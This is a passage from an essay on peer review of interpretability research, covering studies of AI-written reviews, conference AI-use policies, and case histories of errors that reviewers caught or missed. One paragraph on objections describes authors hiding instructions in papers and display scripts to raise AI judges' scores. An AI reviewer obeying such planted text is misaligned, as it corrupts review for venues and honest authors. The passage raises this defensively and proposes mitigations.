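MechEvalAgent checks research against a list, but other researchers have studied AI systems that write whole reviews. The most careful recent comparison, Kim, Yoon and colleagues' *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), is not about interpretability, but it measures the quality of individual criticisms. Most earlier work compared only scores or decisions.

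The study covers 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals in the physical, biological and health sciences, all with public reviews and a public pre-review manuscript. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) reviewed the same manuscripts with access to the figures, supplements and code. The researchers split all the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists from matching subfields then judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and came with enough evidence. This took them 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that rate, an area chair would need about four hours per paper to check three human reviews of average length.

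GPT-5.2 met all three standards in 60.0% of its criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models were statistically indistinguishable from that reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

The comparison somewhat favors the models. Kim and colleagues told the models to make at most five points each and to support them with quotations, while the human reviewers had no such instructions and averaged 8.8 points per review. Submitting only the five best points, with evidence, raises a reviewer's success rate. The models might also have seen some of the papers and reviews in training, since these date from 2020 to 2025. Even so, the result makes it hard to dismiss AI reviews as empty text.

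No human reviewer raised about 26% of the issues that the AI reviewers raised. This supports adding one AI reviewer to a panel, but it gives little reason to add three, because pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. A committee that replaced three people with three models might get three confident reviews that all miss the same problems.

Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. Three account for most of the incorrect criticisms: a limited grasp of a subfield's conventions, excessive criticism of minor issues, and a tendency to lose track of content across long papers and supplementary files. The last is the most worrying for displays, because the median paper in the study had 18 code files and two supplementary files, whereas a display of 10,000 features has 10,000 dashboards. An agent could write a short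 script to sample 30 dashboards instead of loading them all at once, but it would have to come up with that approach.

*PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) is less favorable to AI reviewers. It compared 11,000 AI reviews of 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with the human ones. The models' ratings varied less, were too positive and came with too much confidence, and their reviews often missed specific weaknesses that people had noted. GPT-5 wrote nearly three times as much as the average human reviewer. But the study deliberately imitated a lazy reviewer, with a single prompt and no follow-up, and its five models included small ones. The results show what happens when someone pastes a paper into a chatbot, as some reviewers do, and are weaker evidence about an agent with access to code. Developers have released stronger models since both studies, so the reported error rates are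 probably out of date.

### Judging a display by looking

None of these three studies tested whether an AI system can judge a browsable display by looking at it. MechEvalAgent runs code and reads results. Kim and colleagues scored criticisms of ordinary scientific papers. Żurawicki and colleagues converted each paper to text, so their models had no access to the figures. An agent might be very good at noticing that a repository lacks a baseline and still call a feature clean when its passages share only a common word.

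A language model's labels scored well on Heap and colleagues' random-weight networks, which gives some reason to expect that mistake. A better model wouldn't necessarily avoid it, because the passages for those features often did share a word. An AI reviewer therefore needs blind baseline features as much as a human reviewer does.

A direct test would require few resources. Researchers could take 90 features from a public display, swap the labels on 30 of them, replace another 30 with features from a random-weight model, and ask several people and several AI systems to judge all 90 blind. This would show how often each kind of judge accepts a wrong label and whether both kinds accept the same ones.

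An agent could read all 10,000 dashboards while a person reads 30, but its speed does not remove the need for such a test. Reading everything eliminates sampling error but leaves the agent's own errors, which someone has to measure with a sample. For example, if the agent calls 80% of the features clean, a person might check a random 30 of those it approved and a random 30 of those it rejected, and overturn six of the first group and three of the second. The corrected estimate of the clean share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 66%, with a margin of about 12 points either way. The margin would have been about the same if the person had ignored the agent and judged 60 features at random.

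Agents are more promising for checks that don't require looking at the visualization. An agent could write ten phrases for each of the 10,000 labels, run all 100,000 through the model and list the features that stay inactive on text they should respond to. No human reviewer could do this, and the main output is a number from the model, not an opinion. A person would still have to check that the phrases fit the labels. The reviewer could then spend the ten minutes set aside for label testing on the twenty worst cases.

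### What venues allow

Reviewers may not be allowed to use AI agents for these checks. In its 2026 main track, NeurIPS lets reviewers use only a language model that it supplies through OpenReview, and only on certain papers. They can't share submitted code with any other model, so they can't run MechEvalAgent, which works through Claude Code, on a submission. NeurIPS (2026) is also running an experiment with volunteers, in which each paper is assigned to a review without AI, with open-ended AI help or with more structured guidance. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading. In the track for evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS (2026) bans any use of language models and agents in reviewing.

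ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A forbade all use. Policy B, according to ICML's *LLM Policy*, allowed only some uses, such as giving the submission to a privacy-compliant model. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the chairs rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers with a stake in them had broken the rules they had agreed to.

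For some of the papers and reviewers, ICML assigned the policy at random, which gives the best evidence so far on whether such rules matter. Dudík found that the policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. AI help could still make a difference, because the two groups may have behaved similarly, and a ban seems to be a poor guide to what reviewers do. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the strict policy said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive one admitted to a use that it disallowed. Only 1,486 people answered, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

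*Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) explains that ICLR 2027 authors could get private comments from a Google AI tool for a week in September 2026. Reviewers and area chairs never see these comments. When ICML offered the same tool, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said it had prompted them to run new experiments. The comment period is a sensible time for authors to find out that a display lacks a random draw, since they can still add one.

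Other venues have gone further. AAAI generated an AI review for each of the 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 conference, as Kim and colleagues note. CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, plans to have associate chairs read AI-generated summaries in 2027 and reject 40% to 50% of papers before full review, according to a post by Crichton (2026). This could hurt papers with interactive displays, which would otherwise be a good fit for CHI, because a chair can learn from a summary that a display exists but would have to open it to judge its quality.

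### For and against

The best argument for AI help is that without it, there is often no check at all. Bai and colleagues propose that agents run the code while people judge novelty, framing and scope. They report 20 failures that only their experts found, which supports this division. In one, a figure presented as an average over a whole task came from a single part of it. Kim and colleagues also conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

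Hiemstra calls AI reviewing "completely insane" and suggests that conferences invite their speakers instead. This would remove the need to review tens of thousands of papers but make it harder for unknown researchers to be heard. In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, xz-liu (2026) describes choosing the permissive policy out of enthusiasm for the technology, then becoming uneasy about where it is going after seeing the process as both an author and a reviewer.

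Confidentiality is a more concrete objection, and it is the main reason NeurIPS gives for its rules. Authors submit unpublished work on the understanding that it stays with the reviewers. Manipulation is another objection, since authors have hidden instructions in papers to raise the scores that AI judges give them. NeurIPS warns that even without hidden instructions, authors may tune their text to suit a model. A display has more places to hide an instruction than a PDF, including scripts that human visitors never read. Its dashboards also contain a lot of text from the web, some of which may look like an instruction by accident. Venues can reduce both problems by running the agent themselves, on their own computers and without network access.

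Jessica's objection is harder to resolve through better engineering. She separates integrity checks, such as whether the citations are real and the code is there, from what she calls epistemic filters, which use a measurable signal to decide whether research is good. She considers integrity checks less controversial. Epistemic filters lead researchers to put their effort into whatever the filter rewards. She does not want to ban AI from review, but she wants the people who build these tools to state how they assume the signal relates to the quality of the work.

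A venue could already automate the integrity checks for a display: whether the page opens, whether it holds as many features as the paper reports, and whether the intervention script runs. The share of features that an agent calls clean would make a poor acceptance threshold. If a conference required 80%, authors would delete features from the display until it reached 80%, and the paper would look better though no one would have learned more about the model.

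## Errors that review caught and errors it missed

Whether people or AI agents do the checking, it would help to know which errors peer review tends to catch in this field. A few cases are documented well enough to examine. Review missed an error if a reviewer could have found it from the submission, using methods that existed at the time, and nobody did. It seems unfair to blame reviewers for an error that took a new method or another year of research to find.

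### Two explanations of one small network

There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. These shuffles form a group called S₅. Several researchers have trained networks with one hidden layer to take in two shuffles and output the single shuffle that combines them. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so anyone can check all of a network's answers, but explaining how the network gets them is much harder.

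Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network represents each shuffle *x* as a matrix ρ(*x*), a grid of numbers. Multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for their combination. The network then scores each possible answer *z* by

tr(ρ(*x*) ρ(*y*) ρ(*z*⁻¹))

where *z*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *z*, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest for the correct *z*, because the three shuffles then cancel out. The paper offered four lines of evidence for this account, and ICML accepted it.

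A year later, ICML accepted *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, in which Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied the setup exactly and came to "completely different conclusions". They noticed that each neuron's input took only a few distinct values, which sorted the shuffles into sets called cosets. In their example, a neuron adds a number for the first shuffle to a number for the second, and each number is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The sum is zero exactly when the combined shuffle puts a particular object in a particular place.

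Five of the 25 possible pairs of numbers cancel out in this way. The neuron also outputs zero for the ten pairs with a negative sum, because these neurons can't output negative numbers. A second neuron with the signs reversed has to respond to those pairs. With 25 facts of the form "this object is not in that place", the network can identify any shuffle.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both papers had described individual neurons correctly but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how the neurons multiply two matrices when each neuron can only add its inputs and replace a negative total with zero. Stander and colleagues left many of the weights unexplained, and many networks whose neurons cancel in the right places could still give wrong answers.

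In Wu and colleagues' account, the matrices shuffle a small set of points. For the main example in S₅, these are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and a complete circuit needs at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points, or 25 in all. This also explains why, as the first paper found, networks learn one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. The rarer kind acts on at least ten points, so it needs at least 100 neurons.

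They tested the account by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the correct answer leads by more than that in the idealised network, the real network must also get it right. For 45 of 100 trained networks, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. For roughly half it guaranteed nothing, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any of them. That isn't strong evidence against the coset account, because the program may have relied on overly pessimistic assumptions about details the account leaves open.

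ICML didn't publish its reviews in those years, so outsiders can't tell what the reviewers asked. But the gap in the first explanation was visible in the submission. A reviewer could have asked how the neurons multiply matrices, and the authors could have added that they didn't know. Finding the five points, by contrast, took new research. The method of turning explanations into proofs also appeared only in mid-2024, after both papers had been reviewed.

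The second paper's abstract mentions the contradiction, so its reviewers could hardly have missed it. They could have asked whether the paper's interventions could distinguish the two explanations. Wu and colleagues later ran the same interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and got results in the same direction. A reviewer could have requested such a control in 2024, although a suitable network might have been hard to find then.

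Lan and colleagues begin their case for auditing beyond peer review with this episode, and say the two papers can't be compared because their methods are inconsistent. That description seems slightly off, since Stander and colleagues had reproduced the original setup. Both groups looked at the same kind of network, found a real pattern in its neurons, and took it for a complete explanation. Someone using a feature dashboard could just as easily make the same mistake.

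### A task that the paper defined wrongly

The clearest documented success of review in this field concerns GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied prompts that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and end with words like "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, and said that a circuit of 26 heads does most of the work in three steps:

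1. Find all the names in the sentence.
2. Discard any name that appears twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

Much of their evidence came from interventions, and they also inspected where each head attends. A version they posted on 1 November 2022, while ICLR was reviewing the paper, is probably close to what the reviewers read.

According to a researcher who helped with the authors' response, one critical reviewer pointed out that the paper had defined its task incorrectly. The paper described the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", but its main measure only tested whether the model scored "Mary" above "John". A model could pass this test while ranking a third word above both names. The authors apparently clarified the distinction only near the end of the review.

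The submission contained enough information to catch this. In the November version, GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, but the correct name's average probability is only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later audit of the same model on this task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The prompts may differ somewhat, but one would expect a gap of about 20 points if the model sometimes ranks another word above both names.

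The same reviewer raised a problem with how the paper measured the circuit's performance. Let *f* be the gap between the scores (logits) of the correct and the wrong name. Wang and colleagues averaged *f* over many prompts for the full model M and for the circuit C, and then compared the two averages:

| average of *f*(M) − average of *f*(C) |

The reviewer's alternative was to compare the model and the circuit on each prompt before averaging:

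average of | *f*(M) − *f*(C) |

Suppose the model's gap is 5 on one prompt and 2 on another, while the circuit's is 2 and 5. The averages match, so the circuit scores perfectly on the first measure, even though it's off by 3 on both prompts. Wang and colleagues reported averages of 3.56 for the model and about 3.10 for the circuit, which they described as 87% of the model's performance. The researcher who helped with the response later wrote that the circuit doesn't do well on the prompt-by-prompt measure, but still considered the average the better choice for this task. The average suits a claim about the circuit's overall behavior, but is less suitable for a claim that the circuit explains the model's answer to a particular sentence.

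The conference's programme chairs also asked for a more critical discussion of limitations and for wording that didn't overstate the claims. Nobody had to run any code to find these problems. The reviewer compared a definition with what the authors had measured and noticed that the two didn't match, which is the same work as listing a paper's claims and the evidence for each. Given how often the two NeurIPS committees disagreed, different reviewers might well have missed the mismatch.

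It's harder to establish exactly what the review changed. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on ICLR's website mentions 28 heads and describes the task as one that "requires logical reasoning", while the November version mentions 26 and doesn't use that phrase. The website may have kept an older abstract. Anyone who wants to credit or blame reviewers for a change needs the exact version the reviewers saw.

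### Weaknesses that were already in the PDF

Wang and colleagues reported several results that count against their explanation, and a reviewer could have used them to press for weaker claims. For example, they compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out two groups of heads. The simpler circuit did better than the full one on the headline measure, with an average that differed from the model's by only 0.1, or about 3%. They explain that a high score on this measure doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

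They also tested for missing parts by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the model, to see whether the two still behaved alike. When they chose the heads at random or removed one functional group at a time, the differences were small. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left a difference of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's average of 3.56. One source of such differences is a group of backup heads. When they removed the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the average fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

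The researchers also used the three-step rule to predict that repeating *both* names would confuse the model. They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" a third time instead, the figure was 0.4%, so merely adding a sentence didn't cause the increase. This is good evidence that the model is sensitive to repetition. But when both names are repeated, the rule would discard both and leave nothing to output, and the model still preferred the correct name on more than three-quarters of those prompts. The rule can't explain those successes, and the researchers say they don't fully understand what happens in such cases.

 

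None of this was hidden. Anyone who read the whole PDF could learn that the circuit fails its hardest test.

Other problems came out only later. A co-author retested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that swaps in activity from other prompts wherever the swap shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. The model kept about half of its original average in one version of the test and 22% in a more demanding one. The circuit research had inspired this method, so the reviewers couldn't have asked for it.

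The authors also caught an error themselves. In earlier versions of the work, they "removed" a head by replacing its activity with its average over prompts of the same type. Those prompts all contain a repeated name, so the average still carried the information that *some* name was repeated, and heads that detect repetition looked unimportant. The authors switched to averages over prompts with three unrelated names. A reviewer could have spotted the error from the description of the method, but only by thinking hard about what the average preserves.

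### The dispute over patching a direction

Lin and Liu present the circuit paper as an example of a causal claim with unstated assumptions, and say that a year later Makelov and colleagues diagnosed one way such claims fail. The two papers are less closely connected than this suggests, because Wang and colleagues replaced the output of whole attention heads, whereas *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* is about replacing activity along a single direction or a small set of directions. It also uses the circuit's task as an example where patching a direction works properly.

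Two numbers are enough to reproduce the illusion. Suppose part of a model's internal state is the pair (*u*, *w*). The first number, *u*, is 1 when Mary's name comes first and −1 when John's does, but no later part of the model uses it. The second number, *w*, does affect the output, but it is always 0. A researcher then patches the diagonal direction by copying the sum *u* + *w* from one prompt to another and leaving the difference *u* − *w* unchanged.

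The source prompt has the state (1, 0) and the target has (−1, 0). After the patch, the target's sum is 1 and its difference is still −1, so its state is (0, 1). Now *w* is 1, and the output changes as if the model had read the order of the names from this direction. The model never does this in normal use, because *w* stays at 0.

A reviewer can ask the researcher to patch the two parts separately. Copying only *u* has no effect because nothing reads it, and copying only *w* has no effect because *w* is 0 in both prompts. If an effect appears only when the researcher patches the combination, it probably comes from a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

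*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) appeared about two months after the preprint. It argues that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also fit it. A test based on the definition could then reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. The reply also attributes the illusions they found in practice to how they trained and evaluated their directions.

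Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the published version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (ICLR 2024). Its abstract attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches" to these interventions. This narrower claim seems right. The two-number example proves that the illusion is possible, but it can't show how often it happens in real models. The two sides disagreed mostly about how common the illusion is and what to call an illusion.

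It would be harsh to say that reviewers of earlier papers on patching directions missed an error, because the arithmetic is easy only once somebody has thought of the example. The criticism is fairer for reviewers of later papers, since the example was available by then.

### Attention maps

An earlier dispute is closer to the problem of judging a display by eye. Many language models before 2019 read a sentence into one internal vector **h**ₜ per word, then combined these using attention weights αₜ that add up to 1:

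output = g(Σₜ αₜ **h**ₜ)

Researchers often displayed a model's attention weights as a heat map over the sentence and presented the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested this interpretation on tasks including text classification and question answering. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of each word's importance. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, even though the heat map would have looked very different.

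This can happen because each **h**ₜ also contains information about the surrounding words. In the extreme case where every word has the same vector **h**, the weighted sum is **h** whatever the weights are, and the heat map shows nothing about the prediction.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights one example at a time while keeping the rest of the model fixed, so a trained model might never produce those weights. They trained complete models to produce different attention weights, which was a fairer and harder test. They also replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On some datasets this made little difference to accuracy, so those datasets were of little use for testing whether attention explains anything.

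The conferences that accepted these two papers didn't publish the reviews. A reviewer of the first paper could have seen from the submission how the search worked and asked for the equal-weights baseline, which needs only one more training run per dataset. The rest of the disagreement was about whether an explanation must be the only one that fits, and no experiment could have settled that during review.

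Peer review's larger failure came before either paper. For several years, reviewers had accepted attention heat maps as explanations, even though authors could already have run a basic test by shuffling the attention weights and checking whether the prediction changed. Reviewers seem to have been satisfied because the heat maps looked sensible, as had happened with saliency maps.

### A public review of a feature display

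These cases show how reviewers handle weights, circuits and heat maps, but not whether they open a feature dashboard. One public review of a paper with such a dashboard gives a little evidence on this. *InterPLM* applies sparse autoencoders to a protein language model, which is trained on amino acid sequences instead of words. It claims that the model contains rich, interpretable features of protein biology, and comes with a website where readers can browse them.

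The review appeared on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, so the reviewers were not working for a conference or journal. They call the website a useful platform and credit the paper for comparing its features with two sensible baselines, randomised embeddings and the model's own neurons.

Several of their questions are exactly the ones a display should prompt:

- Do the features still activate when the protein's sequence varies?
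- Do they change for related proteins that have lost the relevant function?
- Why did the authors focus on layer 4, when layer 5 seemed to have more features above their threshold?
- Would turning up a feature work in a harder case than a regular repetition of one amino acid?

But these questions all concern the paper's text and figures. The reviewers don't name a feature they found themselves, report a random draw or describe using the site. They point out that one feature's automatic label refers to a family of enzymes, although most of the proteins that activate the feature have only text-based evidence of belonging to that family. They ask the authors whether those proteins have similar sequences. They could probably have started to answer this themselves by opening the feature's page.

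The reviewers may have browsed the site without mentioning it, and a single review is little evidence of what most reviewers do. It does show that people can ask good questions about a display from the PDF alone. They are less likely to find a bad feature that the authors left out of the PDF. Someone could get a better estimate by counting the reviews that mention an item not shown in the paper, across all accepted papers with a display at one conference.

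Some of the most influential displays have had no peer review. In *EIS XIII* (2024), a critique of Anthropic's research on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, Stephen Casper argues that the company oversold its results and left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, including that of Bolukbasi and colleagues. He says peer review normally reduces such problems. The GPT-2 case supports his point about overstated wording, and a reviewer who knew the literature would probably have asked for the missing citation. It's less clear that review would have improved the evidence, since outside reviewers couldn't have run new tests on a private model.

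### Why these cases don't give an error rate

Nobody knows how many papers of this kind contain serious errors, so a list of known failures can't be used to calculate how often review fails. Suppose that 200 submissions contain a serious error and reviewers catch 150 of them. The authors correct those papers or the venue rejects them, and few people hear about the errors. Other researchers might re-examine one in ten of the 50 papers that reviewers missed, and find the errors in all five. The public record would contain those five failures and hardly any of the 150 successes. If reviewers caught only 50 errors, but researchers re-examined just one in thirty of the remaining papers, the record would again contain five failures.

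The known cases are also unusually easy to check, since anyone can train the shuffle networks on an ordinary computer, and GPT-2 small is a public model that many researchers use for practice. An error in a display of 10,000 features from a private model would be much less likely to come to light. Researchers also seldom study rejected papers, so it's hard to say how often reviewers reject a sound result because they misunderstood it, or reject a flawed paper for the wrong reason and miss the real error.

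A venue could measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Medical journals have sent reviewers manuscripts with deliberate mistakes, and the reviewers typically found only a minority of them. For interpretability, the organisers could take a sound paper and its display and, with the authors' consent, swap some labels, remove a control or replace a random sample with a selected one. They would then know how many errors there were to find, and could count those that reviewers could find in the PDF separately from those that required opening the display.

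## What open review and review after publication add

Open review, in which the reports are public, would have shown outsiders what ICML's reviewers asked about the two explanations of the shuffle networks. Review can also continue after publication, when researchers who want to build on a paper have more reason to check it than a reviewer who has four other papers to review.

### How Distill reviewed an interactive article

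Distill, the journal that published the activation atlas article, ran its reviews on GitHub, a site for storing code and discussing changes to it. Authors put the whole article, including the text, diagrams and code, in a GitHub repository that they could keep private during review. According to Distill (2018), a program automatically built each draft and served it as a password-protected web page. Reviewers could therefore use the same display that readers would later see, instead of a PDF with a link.

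At Distill, an editor first spent one to four weeks deciding whether an article suited the journal, and peer review then took one to three months. Reviewers posted their comments in the issue tracker of the article's repository, a list of numbered discussions that programmers normally use to report bugs. When Distill published an article, it made the repository public, including the reviews. Rejected authors could decide whether to share theirs, so nobody can use the archive to find out how often reviewers rejected sound articles.

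Authors could change the display during review, but GitHub keeps every saved version with its date, so readers can match each review to the draft it describes.

Readers could also open issues after publication, or propose corrections to the text and code. In Distill's first year, they fixed typos, edited some articles more thoroughly and started discussions with authors. If an author didn't address a significant problem, the journal could display the problem in the article's margin. This rule is valuable because someone who downloads an ordinary PDF usually can't tell that another researcher has refuted part of it.

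Some articles linked to notebooks, web pages where readers can run and edit the code behind a diagram. By August 2018, more than 6,000 readers had opened one, about 3% of those who had viewed those articles. Opening a notebook doesn't test a claim, but if one in a hundred of those readers changed something and looked at the result, that would be about 60 people.

### An acting editor for the atlas

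The atlas article was an awkward submission because two of its five authors, Shan Carter and Chris Olah, were Distill editors. Distill barred editors from any role in reviewing their own papers. Instead, it appointed an acting editor from the research community, at arm's length from the authors, and named that person publicly if it published the article. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* lists Phillip Isola, a computer vision researcher, as acting editor, along with three reviews, two anonymous and one signed by David Bau.

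Because Isola and Bau are named, readers can judge whether they were independent enough. The article cites earlier research by both of them, which is hard to avoid in a small field. Bau had helped develop a method for finding meaningful units in networks that generate images, so he was well placed to judge claims about what a detector does. The other two reviews are anonymous, so readers have to trust Isola's choice of reviewers. But anonymity makes it easier to criticise people who run a well-known journal, so a mix of signed and anonymous reviews seems sensible.

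The use of an acting editor covered the decision but not the help authors got beforehand, so authors who had the journal's editors as colleagues still had an advantage. Carter and colleagues thank Arvind Satyanarayan, who had joined Distill's editorial team the previous year, for feedback during development.

Carter and colleagues say that the reviewers' feedback significantly improved the paper, but they don't say which parts changed. Someone could check the repository's history to see, for example, whether the comparison with random-noise patches was already in the draft when the reviews arrived. If it wasn't, the reviewers may deserve credit for the paper's best control. Even so, three reviews and a public record didn't lead to a test on randomly chosen pairs of classes.

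### Why the editors stopped

In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year pause, which later became indefinite. The editors gave several reasons:

- **Time.** Volunteer editors had spent 50 hours or more on some early articles, helping with diagrams, writing and scientific communication.
- **Conflicting roles.** An editor who had mentored an author then had to accept or reject the article. Some authors offered their editors co-authorship, which would have rewarded the work but created a conflict of interest.
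- **Editors' own articles.** Critics said that the journal published too many of them. The editors had held back several that they thought readers would value, to avoid looking corrupt.
- **Doubts about review.** The editors weren't sure how well journal review catches errors. They pointed out that for thousands of papers, the readers are the same handful of researchers who would have to review them.

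They had also hoped that a journal's approval would persuade universities and other institutions to take interactive work seriously, but after four years they no longer believed it would. They thought the main obstacle was the effort and unusual mix of skills that such articles require, and recommended that most authors self-publish.

Only the last item on the list is about whether review works, and the editors based it on experience, not on a count of errors. Most of the 50 hours went into making articles clearer, while a thorough check of a display's claims takes perhaps ten hours. Distill's closure is therefore good evidence that volunteers can't combine reviewing with design help for long, but weak evidence against public reviews. Other venues could easily copy the saved versions, the acting editor and the margin notes. For example, TMLR could add margin notes to its Beyond PDF articles.

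### A paper that people wanted to argue about

The editors also observed that reviewers will spend "orders of magnitude more energy" on a paper that matters to the community if others will treat the reviewers' work as a scientific contribution. They based this on the journal's discussion articles, and the best-known one is a reasonable test of this claim.

*Adversarial examples* are images that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, although people see no difference. In May 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that these mistakes come from real patterns in the data that help with classification but that people can't see. To test this, they altered photographs until a classifier got them wrong, and labelled each one with the classifier's wrong answer. For example, a dog that the classifier called a cat was labelled "cat", though it still looked like a dog to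 people. They then trained a new classifier only on these images, and it still did much better than chance on ordinary photographs.

Three months after a paper on adversarial examples appeared, Distill published comments it had invited from outside researchers. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments from six people, with replies from the original authors. Some commentators spent weeks on replications and new experiments, and no attempt at replication failed. Two commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently rebuilt the experiment on mislabelled images and got the same result, although both were initially sceptical.

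Goh also tested a rival explanation, that the alterations add faint traces of ordinary, visible cat features. In one version of the original experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose each new label at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. Under the fixed rule, a classifier that relied on visible features would learn to call dogs cats and do badly on ordinary photographs, so visible traces can't easily explain success in that version. Goh found that these traces contributed a little in the random version and found no evidence of them in the fixed-rule version.

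Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool a classifier, but training a new classifier on them doesn't help it recognize ordinary photographs. This contradicts the idea that every adversarial example comes from a useful hidden pattern, which a reader could easily take from the original paper's title, but not the narrower claim that some do. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, acknowledge that the comments showed where their explanation should have been clearer.

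The same paper also went through ordinary review. In the one-paragraph summary that accompanies NeurIPS's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), a senior reviewer reports that all the reviewers agreed on the paper's merits early and asks the authors to make the changes they had proposed. Both processes reached a favourable verdict, but the Distill discussion also produced two independent replications, a test of a rival explanation and a counterexample.

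This supports the editors' observation for one paper, but it isn't a fair comparison of open and closed review. Distill chose a paper that was already famous, and some of the commentators were already studying it. The paper's code, models and data were public, and the commentators got a publication for their work. A typical paper with a feature dashboard might have released its material, but it would have none of the other advantages. It makes sense to reserve this kind of discussion for the few papers whose methods many others will use.

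### Publishing on a laboratory's own site

Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Lindsey and colleagues, who published their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku there, all work at the company, and no outside editor decided whether the study should appear. The site also carries informal notes, such as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which asks readers to treat its results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. Nick Turner, the editor named on one of its posts, is also an Anthropic researcher. When the site is cited, it therefore helps to check whether the page is a full paper or an informal note.

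Outsiders can run the circuit-tracing method of Ameisen and colleagues on open-weight models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. This was a sensible choice because it is hard to tell whether a plausible graph of an unknown mechanism is correct.

In July 2026, Anthropic tried something closer to Distill's discussion. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which lists the words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they computed

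J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activity in that layer at token t, and h_final,t′ is the activity in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first would change the second. They averaged it over a thousand prompts, to separate what an activity pattern generally leads the model to say from its effect in one context. Multiplying the current activity by J_ℓ and converting the result to scores gives a ranked list of words.

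In the paper's interactive display of these lists, a reader can hover over any token and layer to see the top words, or pin a word and follow its rank. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. They argue that the model uses a small set of such concepts for reasoning and for reporting on itself, and compare this to the *global workspace*, a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. For example, after they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in these representations, the model identified a Spanish passage as French but still continued it in Spanish.

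### What the invited commentators changed

Anthropic gave three sets of invited commentators advance access to the research. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues) contains three commentaries, including one by Neel Nanda, who leads a rival interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory that inspired the paper, have both expertise and a stake in the result. But they suggested tests that could have counted against the comparison between the model and the human workspace. In people, information tends to enter the workspace completely or not at all, so they asked whether the same was true of the model. Anthropic's researchers added an analysis in which the model's representation of ambiguous evidence stayed ambiguous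 in the early layers, then quickly settled on one interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache also questioned an estimate that the model could hold about 25 concepts at once, since people hold three or four items in working memory. In a further analysis, the 25 words reflected only about six coherent ideas.

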